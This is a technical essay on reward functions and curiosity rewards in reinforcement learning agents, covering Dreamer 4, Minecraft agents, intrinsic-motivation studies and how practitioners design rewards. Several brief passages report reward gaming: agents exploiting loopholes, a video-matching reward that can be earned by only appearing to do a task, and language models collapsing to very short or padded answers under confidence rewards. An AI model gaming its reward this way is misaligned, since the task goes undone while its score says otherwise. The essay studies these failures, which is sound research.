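**Phase 1: learning how the world works.** This phase uses no reward. A network called the tokenizer first learns to compress each video frame into a short code, z, and rebuild the frame from it. During training it sees frames with up to 90% of their patches hidden, and it minimises

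loss = pixel error + 0.2 × perceptual error

The perceptual error compares images by features that matter to how they look, rather than pixel by pixel.

A second network, the dynamics model, then learns to predict the code for each frame from earlier frames and the player's actions. It does this by removing noise. Training mixes the true code with random noise:

z̃ = (1 − τ) × noise + τ × z

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the clean code. The network sees z̃ and outputs ẑ, its guess at the clean code. For the smallest steps, the loss is

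loss = (0.9τ + 0.1) × ‖ẑ − z‖²

The weight at the front gives more importance to cleaner mixtures, which have more to teach.

Removing noise in many small steps would be too slow for the model to run in real time. The network therefore also learns to take large steps, by matching one step of size d to two of its own steps of half that size:

loss = (0.9τ + 0.1) × (1 − τ)² × ‖(ẑ − z̃)/(1 − τ) − (b′ + b″)/2‖²

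The term (ẑ − z̃)/(1 − τ) is the direction the large step would move the code, and b′ and b″ are the directions of the two half-steps. After training, the model can generate each frame in four steps.

**Phase 2: learning to act and to recognise success.** The developers defined 20 tasks, such as mining a log, opening a furnace, making an iron pickaxe and mining a diamond. The recordings include a log of game events, which let them mark each moment with a reward of 1 if the player had just completed the task and 0 otherwise. The network now also receives the name of a task, and learns to predict the player's actions and the rewards from the current moment to eight steps ahead:

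loss = −Σ ln p(aₜ₊ₙ | hₜ) − Σ ln p(rₜ₊ₙ | hₜ), for n = 0 to 8

Here hₜ is the network's summary of the situation and the task. The first sum trains the agent to imitate people, and the second trains the reward predictor. Training also continues to use the loss from phase 1, to preserve the network's model of how the world works.

**Phase 3: practising in imagination.** The developers now freeze the world model and the reward predictor, and keep a frozen copy of the imitating policy. Starting from a recorded situation, the agent chooses actions, the world model generates what happens, and the reward predictor scores it. A new value function learns to predict the return R, which Dreamer 4 calculates in the same way as earlier Dreamers. The policy then minimises

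loss = (0.5/N₋) × Σ₋ ln π(a|s) − (0.5/N₊) × Σ₊ ln π(a|s) + (0.3/N) × Σ KL(π ‖ π_human)

Of the N imagined moments, the minus group contains the N₋ that turned out worse than the value function predicted, and the plus group contains the other N₊. The first term makes the actions in the minus group less likely, and the second makes those in the plus group more likely.

Only the sign of the difference matters. An action that beat the prediction by 0.01 is reinforced as strongly as one that beat it by 10, so tasks with larger returns don't dominate training. The plus and minus groups also each have a total weight of 0.5. If 20 of 100 moments are in the plus group, each of them has a weight of 0.5/20 = 0.025, and each of the 80 in the minus group has a weight of 0.5/80, or about 0.006.

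The last term keeps the agent close to the imitated policy, as in VPT, but measures the divergence in the opposite direction. VPT penalises the agent most when it stops doing things that people often do, which protects half-learned skills, whereas Dreamer 4 penalises it most for doing things that people rarely do. This keeps Dreamer 4 within reasonable behaviour, where its world model is probably also more reliable.

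### What practice added to imitation

Hafner and colleagues tested the agents in the real game over 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes each. The table shows how often each agent obtained four of the items.

| Item | Imitation from scratch | Imitation starting from Gemma 3 | Imitation with the world model | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 53.8% | 76.7% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ingot | 4.3% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 39.5% |
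| Iron pickaxe | 0.6% | 11.2% | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |

(Gemma 3 is a Google model trained on text and images.) The last two columns differ only in phase 3, so they show the effect of learning from reward. Phase 3 made almost no difference to the success rate for the stone pickaxe, which the imitating agent could already make, but it raised the rate for the iron pickaxe by 12 percentage points. It also cut the average time to make an iron pickaxe from 17 minutes to 13. Only Dreamer 4 found any diamonds, in about seven of the 1,000 episodes.

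During the test, the developers gave the agent a fixed list of 25 instructions, beginning with ten logs and ending with diamonds, so the agent did not plan the steps to the diamond itself. Hafner and colleagues suggest future work on discovering such intermediate goals automatically.

### Rewards and goals in words

Item rewards need a developer to write down which events count, which is hard for a goal such as building an attractive house. MineDojo, which Linxi Fan and colleagues introduced in 2022, lets the developer describe the task in a sentence. A model trained on online Minecraft videos and their transcripts then judges how well a short clip of the agent's play matches the sentence, compared with descriptions of other activities. In one version, the reward is

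r = max(P − 1/N, 0)

P is the probability that the model gives to the right description, and N is the number of descriptions. With 32 descriptions and a probability of 0.5, the reward is 0.5 − 1/32, or about 0.47. If the model does no better than guessing, the reward is 0.

MineDojo's agents learned short tasks, such as milking a cow or shearing a sheep, without hand-written shaping rewards. Their reward depends on whether a video clip of the agent's play looks like the activity, so an agent could in principle earn some of it by appearing to do the task without completing it.

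Voyager, a 2023 agent from Guanzhi Wang and colleagues, has no numerical reward and never changes the weights of the language model it uses, GPT-4. GPT-4 proposes a task based on a text description of the agent's situation, then writes a program to carry it out. The program controls the player through Mineflayer, a software library for Minecraft bots. GPT-4 then checks, under a separate prompt, whether the task succeeded. If it did, Voyager saves the program for later use. If not, GPT-4 revises the program.

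Voyager's developers told GPT-4 that the overall aim was to discover as many diverse things as possible, which they compared to novelty search. Voyager therefore comes closest of the Minecraft agents to having curiosity, but its curiosity is an instruction that GPT-4 interprets rather than a quantity that a learning algorithm increases. Voyager made a diamond tool in one of three runs. It also had much more help from its controls, which, as Hafner and colleagues note, include commands to explore until a resource turns up and to automatically mine a chosen material within 32 metres.

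### Beating the game without a reward

MineDojo's developers had set a harder goal, defeating the Ender Dragon, which is the closest thing Minecraft has to an ending. Language-model agents achieved it in 2026. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes the most hands-off attempt, in which four agents started in a new world with one paragraph about the goal. Like Voyager, the agents wrote programs for Mineflayer, but they were given no curriculum or game-specific tools. They killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes, having written 2,783 programs and died 605 times.

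No reward function scored the agents during the run. Their instructions contained the goal and requests to share useful lessons, report honestly and avoid exploiting flaws in the game or its evaluation. The agents divided the work and recovered each other's belongings after deaths. When one drowned carrying all twelve items needed to open the dragon's portal, two agents sent a teammate the location and the time left before the items would vanish. Nobody had told them to rescue items, but doing so helped the team reach its goal, so it is weak evidence of concern for one another.

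The goal also affected how the agents treated death. DreamerV3 lost reward for each heart of damage, and its episode ended when it died. When the Gemini agents died, they lost time and belongings but could start again from their beds. All four once jumped into the void on purpose, because leaving the area would reset a dragon that was stuck.

Faldor and colleagues list several limits. They report a single run on Easy difficulty, and Mineflayer gave the agents data on blocks hidden behind rock and on the dragon's internal state. The model had learned a lot about Minecraft from its training data. Two earlier projects had killed the dragon with more help. One gave Claude Opus 5 a set of 37 high-level tools, and the other used a known world on Peaceful difficulty.

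### Milestones in recent work

Developers who train agents in Minecraft still rely on milestones. *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026) rewards twelve events on the way to an iron pickaxe and limits how many times each is rewarded. The agent gets 1 for each of its first four logs, 20 for a stone pickaxe and 30 for the iron pickaxe, and the maximum total is 140. As in VPT, the limits stop an agent from getting a high score by repeatedly chopping trees.

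*Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents* (2026) also combines methods from earlier agents. Its agent trains a world model, imitates human play and learns from reward, and the paper scores it on the MineRL milestones.

Language models can now write such rewards. In the Craftium experiment, *ARM-FM* used a language model to produce a reward machine, a small program that tracks which stage of a task the agent has reached and rewards it for moving to the next. The PPO agent that had failed with the diamond-only reward consistently learned the full sequence with the reward machine. The language model generated the intermediate goals that people wrote by hand for VPT and DreamerV3.

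Milestones are also the usual way to test agents that receive no reward. *EviCraft* (2026) measures six models' progress up to a diamond pickaxe and gives credit for later items even if an agent skipped a step, for instance by finding a tool in a village chest. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) extends the milestones to the Ender Dragon.

### Comparing the agents

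| Agent | What triggers reward | Who defined it | Human data | Intrinsic reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT (2022) | Obtaining items, up to set quantities | OpenAI researchers | 2,000 hours of recorded play and 70,000 hours of online video | None | Diamond in almost 20% of 10-minute episodes, diamond pickaxe in 2.5% |
| MineDojo (2022) | Play that matches a description | The developers write the description, and a trained model judges the match | Online videos with transcripts | None | Short tasks, such as milking a cow |
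| DreamerV3 (2023) | 12 milestones, plus small changes for health | MineRL organisers, adjusted by Hafner's group | None | None, apart from an entropy bonus | Diamond in 0.4% of episodes of up to 30 minutes |
| Voyager (2023) | No numerical reward | GPT-4 sets tasks and checks success | Text that GPT-4 learned from | None, but its instructions ask for variety | Diamond tool in one of three runs |
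| Dreamer 4 (2025) | Predicted completion of one of 20 tasks | Hafner's group, using logged game events | 2,541 hours of recorded play | None | Diamond in 0.7% of 60-minute episodes |
| Gemini 4 Argon team (2026) | No reward during the run | Researchers state one goal | Text and other data that the model learned from | None | Killed the Ender Dragon in its only run |

The success rates can't be used to rank the reward functions, because the agents played under very different conditions. VPT and Dreamer 4 used a mouse and keyboard, DreamerV3 had simpler controls and faster mining, and the language-model agents wrote programs. The amount of practice also varied widely. VPT's reinforcement learning took 194,000 hours of play, about 140 times as much as DreamerV3's, while Dreamer 4 had no practice in the real game. Dreamer 4's 0.7% success rate is therefore more impressive than a comparison with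 VPT's 20% suggests.

### Demonstrations in place of curiosity

DeepMind built a curiosity reward for Atari's hardest games. In Minecraft, where exploration is at least as hard, OpenAI used videos of people playing, and Hafner's group used recorded play for Dreamer 4. These recordings partly replace a curiosity reward, and they also show the agent which new situations are useful. Neither team reported testing a curiosity reward against demonstrations in Minecraft, so their choice doesn't show that curiosity would have failed. It might still be a poor guide there, because the world is endless and randomly generated, and an agent can always find a new view by walking on.

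The language-model agents could draw on even more human knowledge, including written advice about the game. A brain-like learner starting from scratch would have none of this at first, so DreamerV3 is the most relevant comparison. It found diamonds without curiosity or demonstrations, but its developers had also rewarded the eleven milestones before the diamond and simplified the controls. When VPT's developers trained an agent from scratch with similar item rewards and ordinary controls, it never learned to collect logs reliably.

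## Does a curiosity reward make agents more capable?

Byrnes's prediction assumes that developers will find a curiosity reward useful. The agents described so far provide mixed evidence for this. Agent57 used curiosity to reach the first points in Pitfall!, while MuZero, AdA and DreamerV3 did well on most of their tasks without it. These agents differ in many other ways, so experiments that change only the reward are more informative. They suggest that curiosity helps a lot when rewards are hard to find or the task is not yet known. Elsewhere it often makes little difference, and sometimes it lowers scores.

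### Playing with no task at all

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two-player Pong, two simulated robot tasks and two versions of a 3D maze. The reward was the agent's error in predicting what its own action would lead to:

r = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

Here φ condenses a screen into a list of features, and f predicts the features of the next screen from the current screen and action. Using the raw pixels as φ worked badly everywhere, probably because small, irrelevant details dominated the prediction error. A φ trained to help guess the agent's actions, like the one in Never Give Up, produced agents that beat random play in 75% of the Atari games. A φ with fixed random weights did almost as well, at 70%.

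Some of the agents did much better than random play, which is a low standard. In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained on 2,048 parallel copies of the game discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. In two-player Pong, where curiosity-driven agents controlled both paddles, the rallies grew so long that they broke the Atari emulator.

The researchers also hid the end of each game from the learning algorithm. In Breakout, a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays alive is enough to produce a high score, so a signal marking death could have revealed much of the task. The agents still learned to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well.

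Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works in games because designers lead players onward with a steady supply of new things. In games where novelty and score were not linked, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, a curious agent could do worse than a random one. Games are therefore a favourable test, since offices and laboratories are not arranged so that whatever is new is also useful.

Curiosity helped most clearly when the researchers combined it with a task reward. They placed an agent in a maze of nine rooms and gave it a reward of 1 for reaching the room furthest from the start. PPO never found the goal with this reward alone, but typically learned to reach it every time once curiosity was added. The researchers also added a curiosity reward to the game score in five Atari games with sparse rewards, which improved results in four. They expected no such benefit where rewards are frequent.

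### The noisy TV

The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. This tested the noisy-TV problem, which until then had mostly been a thought experiment.

Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, give a formula that explains the problem. For an ideal predictor, the average surprise at a new observation has two parts:

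average surprise = information about how the world works + remaining randomness

Suppose an agent keeps flipping a coin that it already knows is fair. It learns nothing more about the coin, but each flip still carries one bit of surprise, so a reward for surprise never runs out.

Burda and colleagues point out that an agent would fall into the same trap without true randomness if its world model were too weak to learn a regular pattern, or if it could not see what causes the pattern. Both conditions are likely in a complicated world.

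One remedy is Plan2Explore's reward for disagreement among several predictors. In *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) note that this requires training several models, and describe a second remedy that estimates the noise and subtracts it. A third is to reward learning progress, or how much the predictions improve. *Online Reward-Punishment Learning from Fixed-Channel Perceptual Event Streams without Environment Rewards* (2026) lists recent examples and adds that results with intrinsic rewards depend strongly on implementation details.

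### Sixty Atari games with one learner

Curiosity rewards gained much of their reputation from results on the game Montezuma's Revenge. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) introduced a bonus based on pseudo-counts, which estimate how often an agent has seen similar screens, and reported quick progress on this game and on Venture. Later teams reported higher scores with newer bonuses, but they often also changed the learning algorithm or the amount of training.

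Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) removed these differences in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*. They tested one learning algorithm, Rainbow, with each of four bonuses: two kinds of pseudo-count, random network distillation (RND), and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), which rewards prediction error much as in the 2018 study. The baseline was ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action it rates best. Early in training, ε fell from 100% to 1%. They also tested NoisyNets, which has no bonus and explores by adding learned noise to the network's weights. Agents trained for 200 million frames on each of 60 games.

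In Montezuma's Revenge, RND and both pseudo-count bonuses reached about 5,000 points, far above ε-greedy. RND did no better than the older pseudo-counts. In six other games known to be hard to explore, no bonus had a clear advantage, and ε-greedy did best in Gravitar. Across all 60 games, the bonuses raised scores in a few and lowered them by about as much in others.

The table shows average scores on some of the games after 50 million frames, a quarter of the way through training.

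| Game | ε-greedy, no bonus | RND | Pseudo-counts (CTS version) | ICM | NoisyNets, no bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 553 | 2,790 | 2,550 | 1,161 | 2,493 |
| Private Eye | 128 | 320 | 949 | 12,156 | 96 |
| Gravitar | 1,148 | 991 | 636 | 951 | 904 |
| Venture | 1,460 | 1,435 | 1,118 | 1,443 | 1,220 |
| Seaquest | 4,916 | 5,037 | 19,228 | 3,332 | 4,433 |
| Chopper Command | 6,438 | 2,087 | 6,505 | 5,840 | 5,589 |
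| Robotank | 62 | 62 | 5 | 61 | 64 |
| Asterix | 5,722 | 6,489 | 4,959 | 5,932 | 13,982 |

Venture was one of the two games in which a pseudo-count bonus made the biggest difference in 2016, when the agent was DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning program. With the stronger Rainbow algorithm, the bonus no longer helped.

Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow already provides some of the benefit of a bonus. Rainbow stores past experience and replays the most instructive moments more often, so it can learn from a rare success without being rewarded for returning to it.

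They also checked whether the tuning or too little training explained the bonuses' poor results. They had tuned the settings on Montezuma's Revenge, which might have made the agents explore too much in other games, but tuning two of the bonuses on five easier games instead did not change the overall result. When they trained the agents for a billion frames, scores on the hard games mostly levelled off or fell, and only RND kept improving in Montezuma's Revenge.

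The study does not show that curiosity is useless in Atari games. In an earlier version of it, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that they used RND's bonus without other techniques that had been critical to its published score. They also did not test Never Give Up, which came out later. At 50 million frames, every agent in the 60-game study still had a slightly negative score in Pitfall!, a game in which Never Give Up scored well even without its RND component. That success probably came from its short-term novelty measure, which none of the four earlier bonuses had.

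### Twenty-four rewards in one Dreamer

Both of those studies used model-free agents, whereas Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to have a learned world model. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, ran the broadest comparison for agents of that kind. They put 24 intrinsic rewards into DreamerV3 and measured how useful the resulting world models were for later tasks. They sorted the rewards into three families:

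| Family | What earns reward | Number tested | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | Prediction error, uncertainty or learning progress | 9 | RND, Never Give Up, Plan2Explore's disagreement |
| Entropy | Reaching situations unlike those already in memory | 4 | Proto-RL, which measures distance from stored examples |
| Competency | Actions or skills with distinguishable results | 11 | Empowerment, DIAYN |

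DIAYN, short for "Diversity Is All You Need", gives the agent a random label at the start of each episode and rewards it for behaving so that a second network can predict the label. As a result, the agent learns distinct skills, such as different ways of moving.

As in Plan2Explore, one actor and critic explore using only the intrinsic reward, and a separate pair learns the task inside the world model from predicted task rewards. During exploration, the reward predictor learns from any task rewards the agent encounters, but it can't change the world model or where the agent goes. An intrinsic reward therefore affects the world model only through the experience the agent collects while pursuing it.

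The researchers used two kinds of test. In the zero-shot test, the task actor had practised only in imagination. In the few-shot test, they kept the world model and stored experience, replaced the task actor, critic and reward predictor with untrained ones, and allowed a limited amount of real practice. Starting with an untrained actor prevented an agent from scoring well just because it had already learned the right movements.

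The zero-shot results depended heavily on the environment. On 25 simulated control tasks, in which the agent senses its own joints, many intrinsic rewards led to about the same score as training on the task. Craftax was much harder: the agent sees only images, and many achievements depend on earlier ones, such as gathering materials before making a stone pickaxe. After 5 million steps of exploration, the best agent reached 51% of the score of an agent trained on the task. Many entropy and competency rewards that had beaten random exploration on the control tasks did no better than it in Craftax.

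Never Give Up did best in the few-shot test in Craftax. After 500,000 steps of task practice, the agent pretrained by exploring with this method scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for one that started from scratch. The agent without pretraining needed about 3.1 million steps to reach 15.8, about six times as much practice.

That figure leaves out the 5 million steps of exploration. With those included, the curious agent took 5.5 million steps to reach a score that ordinary training reached in 3.1 million. For a single known task, training on it from the start would have been quicker. If the same world model helped equally with a second task, the totals would be 6 million steps for the curious agent and 6.2 million for ordinary training, and the curious agent's advantage would grow with every further task.

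Another experiment tested whether one world model could serve several tasks. The researchers let a simulated two-legged walker explore the environment for a standing task, then used its world model to learn walking and running. As a group, curiosity rewards again did best, and many curious agents learned the new tasks better than an agent whose experience came from practising standing. Plan2Explore's developers had found a similar result with their simulated cheetah.

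### How far the family ranking can be trusted

Keller and colleagues conclude that curiosity rewards are the strongest family overall, though no single reward was best in every case. The next table shows the few-shot gain for some of the rewards, averaged across nine combinations of task, observation type and world model. A gain of 10 means the agent outscored one trained from scratch by 10% of a fully task-trained agent's score.

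| Reward | Family | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RL | Entropy | +25.8 |
| Never Give Up | Curiosity | +23.8 |
| RND | Curiosity | +20.1 |
| Disagreement | Curiosity | +19.8 |
| Plain prediction error | Curiosity | +17.7 |
| ICM | Curiosity | +12.8 |
| A variant of APT, which also rewards distance from past experience | Entropy | −1.7 |

An entropy reward has the highest average here. The family ranking instead averages the four best methods in each family. There were only four entropy rewards, so even the weak ones counted, while the ranking left out the five worst curiosity methods and the seven worst competency methods. Plain prediction error beat the more elaborate ICM, perhaps because DreamerV3's world model already supplies the useful features that ICM has to learn separately.

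The researchers attribute Never Give Up's success in Craftax to its two kinds of memory. This is plausible but uncertain, because the short-term memory in their version covers much less experience than in the original. The exploring actor learns from imagined sequences of 15 steps, and only earlier steps in the same sequence count as familiar. In Agent57, the short-term memory covered a whole episode.

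Competency rewards did especially badly when the agent had to learn from images. Keller and colleagues suspect this is because these rewards rely on estimates of mutual information (how much one thing reveals about another), which are hard to make from complex observations. The set-up may also have put these rewards at a disadvantage, because methods such as DIAYN are meant to produce reusable skills, and the task actor could not use the skills the explorer had learned. Some of the empowerment rewards were also simplified substitutes that did not search for the actions that give the agent the most control. The results are therefore a poor reason to rule out empowerment as a drive for a more capable learner.

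### Rewards that agents can collect without exploring

Even a reward that measures what it should may lead to poor exploration. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove this with an imaginary machine that has an alarm and a display. When the machine starts, the agent must choose one of two permanent modes:

- In inspection mode, the agent learns at once whether the alarm will ever ring. The display then goes blank.
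- In play mode, the agent never gets this answer, but its buttons control a digit on the display, which also changes colour at random.

The agent can observe the alarm in both modes and already knows the rule behind the display. Inspection therefore provides everything worth learning from play mode, plus the answer about the alarm. Several intrinsic rewards still favour play mode. A bonus for rarely seen observations adds up to more in play mode over a long enough period, because the display keeps changing. A reward for surprise favours play mode's random colours. Empowerment gives a reward of one bit whenever the agent can set the digit, which is half the time in play mode and never in inspection mode.

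Viteri and colleagues also give a positive result. A reward for the total information gained always favours the more informative policy if there are finitely many possible worlds, the agent considers each of them possible, and later gains count as much as early ones. Their proofs are about policies that maximise the reward perfectly, whereas a real agent may learn useful things on its way to a bad policy.

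In the research agenda *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, Belikov (2026) calls one common failure "camping on a toy". An empowerment-driven agent might play endlessly with a switch that has many settings, because the switch is easy to control and its results are predictable. Some information rewards have the same flaw. Each throw of a fair die reveals which face is up, so the agent earns about 2.6 bits every time without learning anything of lasting use. Belikov also describes novelty scores that developers rescale within each batch of experience. As the agent's behaviour becomes more repetitive, rescaling magnifies the small differences that remain, so the scores can stay high while exploration shrinks.

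Belikov doubts that a better reward alone can solve this, and proposes combining rewards and making energy scarce. In his planned predator-and-prey world, every action would use energy, and a hungry agent's movements would become weaker and less reliable. Eating would earn no direct reward, but an agent rewarded for empowerment would have to eat to keep control of its body. The need to eat should also eventually draw it away from a toy. Belikov has not yet reported results from this world.

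Rewarding an agent for meeting a bodily need can also distract it from its task. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) studies agents that get a capped reward for satisfying an internal need and can take an action that earns this reward without helping with the task. Trained agents could settle for this shortcut, even though the best policy in every layout the researchers checked still solved the task. The failure therefore came from poor learning. With a large enough penalty on the shortcut, agents solved the task again.

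Language models show a related problem with rewards for confidence, which are intrinsic but close to the opposite of curiosity. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports that such rewards eventually collapse, whatever the settings. One of them multiplies the probabilities of all the words in an answer, so the model learns to write very short answers. Averaging the probabilities instead encourages it to pad answers with repetitive text.

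### Measuring learning progress without retraining

Learning progress avoids the noisy TV, but measuring it normally means updating the world model after each observation and testing it again. Elmoznino and colleagues, most of them at Google, tried a cheaper method based on in-context learning, in which a trained sequence model adapts its predictions to the examples in its input without any change to its weights. The researchers ask the model to predict later observations twice, once with a given observation in its input and once with that observation hidden:

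r = Σ [ln p(later observation | full history) − ln p(later observation | history with this one hidden)]

The sum runs over all later observations. If seeing one result raises the predicted probability of a later one from 0.25 to 0.5 and changes nothing else, the reward for the first result is ln 2, or about 0.69. Random static doesn't help predict anything later, so its average reward is zero.

The researchers tested this reward in three settings where the agent chooses experiments. In one, the agent mapped an unknown function whose measurements were noisy in a checkerboard pattern. The other two were the code-breaking game Mastermind and a game about discovering how potions change stones. A plain reward for surprise worked well in both games. But when the researchers added noise to the games, for example by making one colour in Mastermind give misleading feedback, agents rewarded for surprise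 learned less than agents that acted at random. The new reward still worked well in the noisy versions, as did an older measure of learning progress. In the mapping task, both of these rewards did as well as a reward based directly on the final test.

In these settings, what the agent observes depends on the experiment it picks, not on where its last action left it. Most environments are different, including the world a brain-like AGI would act in. For these harder cases, Elmoznino and colleagues prove that no reward computed from a finite number of the model's predictions always equals the information gained. Their own reward adds reward for observations that only help predict the next moment. For example, an agent with nothing left to learn about wind would still be rewarded for seeing where a drifting leaf is, because that helps it predict where the leaf will be a second later.

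### When curiosity pays

Curiosity is most valuable when rewards are scarce, nobody can demonstrate the task, and the developers do not yet know what they will want the agent to do. A brain-like learner that starts from scratch would face similar conditions early in its training, so its developers would have good reason to try a curiosity reward. The benefit can be large, as in the nine-room maze, where the agent without curiosity learned nothing.

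The developers could also replace a curiosity reward by rewarding milestones, as in Minecraft, choosing tasks of suitable difficulty, as for XLand and AdA, or letting the agent learn from recordings of people. All of these methods need someone who knows roughly what progress looks like, or at least how to recognise success. Curiosity is therefore hardest to replace in work such as original research, where often nobody has that knowledge.

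Developers who find curiosity useful at first may not keep it. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that developers usually set the weight of an intrinsic reward by hand and leave it fixed, although the best weight can vary between tasks and stages of training. If they judge the agent by its results on a task, they have a reason to lower the weight once the agent can find rewards without curiosity, and Agent57's bandit did lower it in some games. The experiments therefore give stronger support to the prediction that developers would use curiosity to train a brain-like learner than to the idea that curiosity would remain a permanent drive.

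## How do developers choose a reward function?

Developers mostly choose reward functions by trial and error. They write a first version or copy an existing one, train an agent, watch what it does, and adjust the reward. The final reward depends on what they can easily measure, what makes the agent learn quickly, what raises its score, and which failures they notice. Under this process, developers would reward an agent for treating people well only if one of these factors led them to.

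### What practitioners report

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners from the AI research divisions of two large companies and from two US research universities. All had designed a reward function in the year before the survey, and half had most recently designed one for a robotics task. The table shows how they wrote the first version of their reward function. They could give more than one answer.

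| Basis for the first version | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Intuition about how the agent would learn | 15 |
| A reward function that someone else had written | 15 |
| Knowledge of how the agent should behave | 13 |
| A performance objective for the task | 10 |
| Demonstrations, including methods that infer a reward from them | 6 |

Twenty-two of the 24 (92%) then refined their reward function by trial and error, most often by watching what the trained agent did. Thirteen changed the reward because the agent stopped improving before it was good enough, and seven because the agent was exploiting a loophole.

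This is a small sample of volunteers, but *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern. It reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train self-driving cars. The researchers behind eight of the papers explained how they had designed their rewards, and all eight teams had used trial and error.

In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 15 of the 24 practitioners started from someone else's reward function, which suggests that developers are considerably more likely to use a reward function if it already exists. Booth and colleagues did not ask whether the practitioners had considered curiosity or social rewards.

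### Rewarding what is easy to measure

A reward function has to return a number, so developers need something software can calculate. In Cart Pole, a classic exercise in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the reward depends on how long the pole stays up. Even a win in Go needs a precise definition. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) points out that Go's rule sets conflict in rare cases, so the developers of Go programs had to adopt one that a computer could apply to any finished game.

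Mathewson argues that writing rewards by hand has worked because people also programmed the environments. Nobody programmed the real world, and writing a new reward function for every task there would take too much work. Mathewson expects rewards to keep coming from people, but wants developers to collect human judgements of agents' behaviour on a large scale and train reward models on those judgements.

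A hand-written reward function for driving can leave out a lot. Knox and colleagues list things a good one might cover, including progress, journey time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the car, passengers' experience and effects on people outside the car. They examined ten of the 19 papers in detail and judged that each paper's reward function left out at least one of these. The reward functions most often included progress, time and collisions, which are among the easiest to calculate in a simulator.

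An agent has no incentive to protect anything its reward leaves out, unless doing so helps it earn reward. For example, if a driving agent's reward covers speed and collisions but not comfort, the agent may brake safely but so late that it frightens the passengers. The researchers who wrote these rewards presumably did not want this. Researchers could similarly leave social drives out of an agent's reward without having decided that those drives were undesirable.

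### Rewarding what speeds up training

OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2, had a reward function with many parts that its developers set by hand. In the game, two teams of five characters, called heroes, each try to destroy a building in the other team's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, during which the agent makes about 20,000 decisions for each hero, so a reward for winning comes very late.

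Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore rewarded events that human players generally consider good. They chose the events and weights at the start of the project, using team members' knowledge of the game, and later made only minor changes. The table shows some of the events and their weights.

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
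|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 | One hero |
| Dying | −1 | One hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | One hero |
| Each second in the wrong lane of the map | −0.15 | One hero |

Killing an enemy has a reward of −0.6. This only reduces the total reward for a kill, because the kill also brings gold and experience, which have large rewards of their own.

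The developers multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6^(T/10), where T is the number of minutes played. A barracks is worth more than a win at the start of a game, but after 40 minutes the factor is 0.13, so a barracks is worth about 0.8 and a win is still worth 5. They did this because heroes become much more powerful during a game, and the far greater rewards they collect near the end would otherwise have dominated learning. They also subtracted the other team's average reward from each hero's, so that one team could gain only at the other's expense.

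Another setting, "team spirit" (τ), controlled how much the heroes shared their rewards:

r = (1 − τ) × (the hero's own reward) + τ × (the team's average reward)

Suppose one hero earns 3 and the other four earn nothing, so the average is 0.6. With τ at 0.3, the first hero receives 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 2.28, and each of the others receives 0.18. With τ at 1, all five receive 0.6. The developers started with a low τ so that each hero could learn basic skills from the results of its own actions, then raised it because they wanted the team to win. Team spirit changes how the heroes share rewards, but the rewards still measure success in the game.

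OpenAI Five beat the world champions in April 2019. In a smaller experiment, Berner and colleagues rewarded an agent only for winning or losing. To their surprise, it still learned to consistently beat a program with hand-written rules. It reached 155 on their skill scale, where random play scores 0 and the version that beat the champions scores 254. But Mathewson quotes the developers as saying that it "trained an order of magnitude slower". The researchers had also made this agent give far more weight to distant rewards, so the reward was not the only difference. Still, for a project that trained for ten months, a tenfold slowdown would be a strong reason to add intermediate rewards.

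Other developers have adopted similar rewards. In *Gym-μRTS* (2021), an agent learning a simpler strategy game gets 10 for winning, 1 for each resource it harvests, 4 for each combat unit it produces and 1 for each valid attack. Harvesting ten resources therefore earns as much as winning. Its developers chose these weights "by hand with very little tuning", and avoided a very large reward for winning because of anecdotal evidence that large numbers can disrupt learning.

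### The best reward for a limited agent

Such rewards may look like a compromise between what developers want and what their agents can learn from. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, show that an agent may do better at the designer's objective if it learns from a different reward. Their optimal reward framework separates the reward from the designer's objective, which they call fitness:

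r* = the reward function r that gives the highest average F(h)

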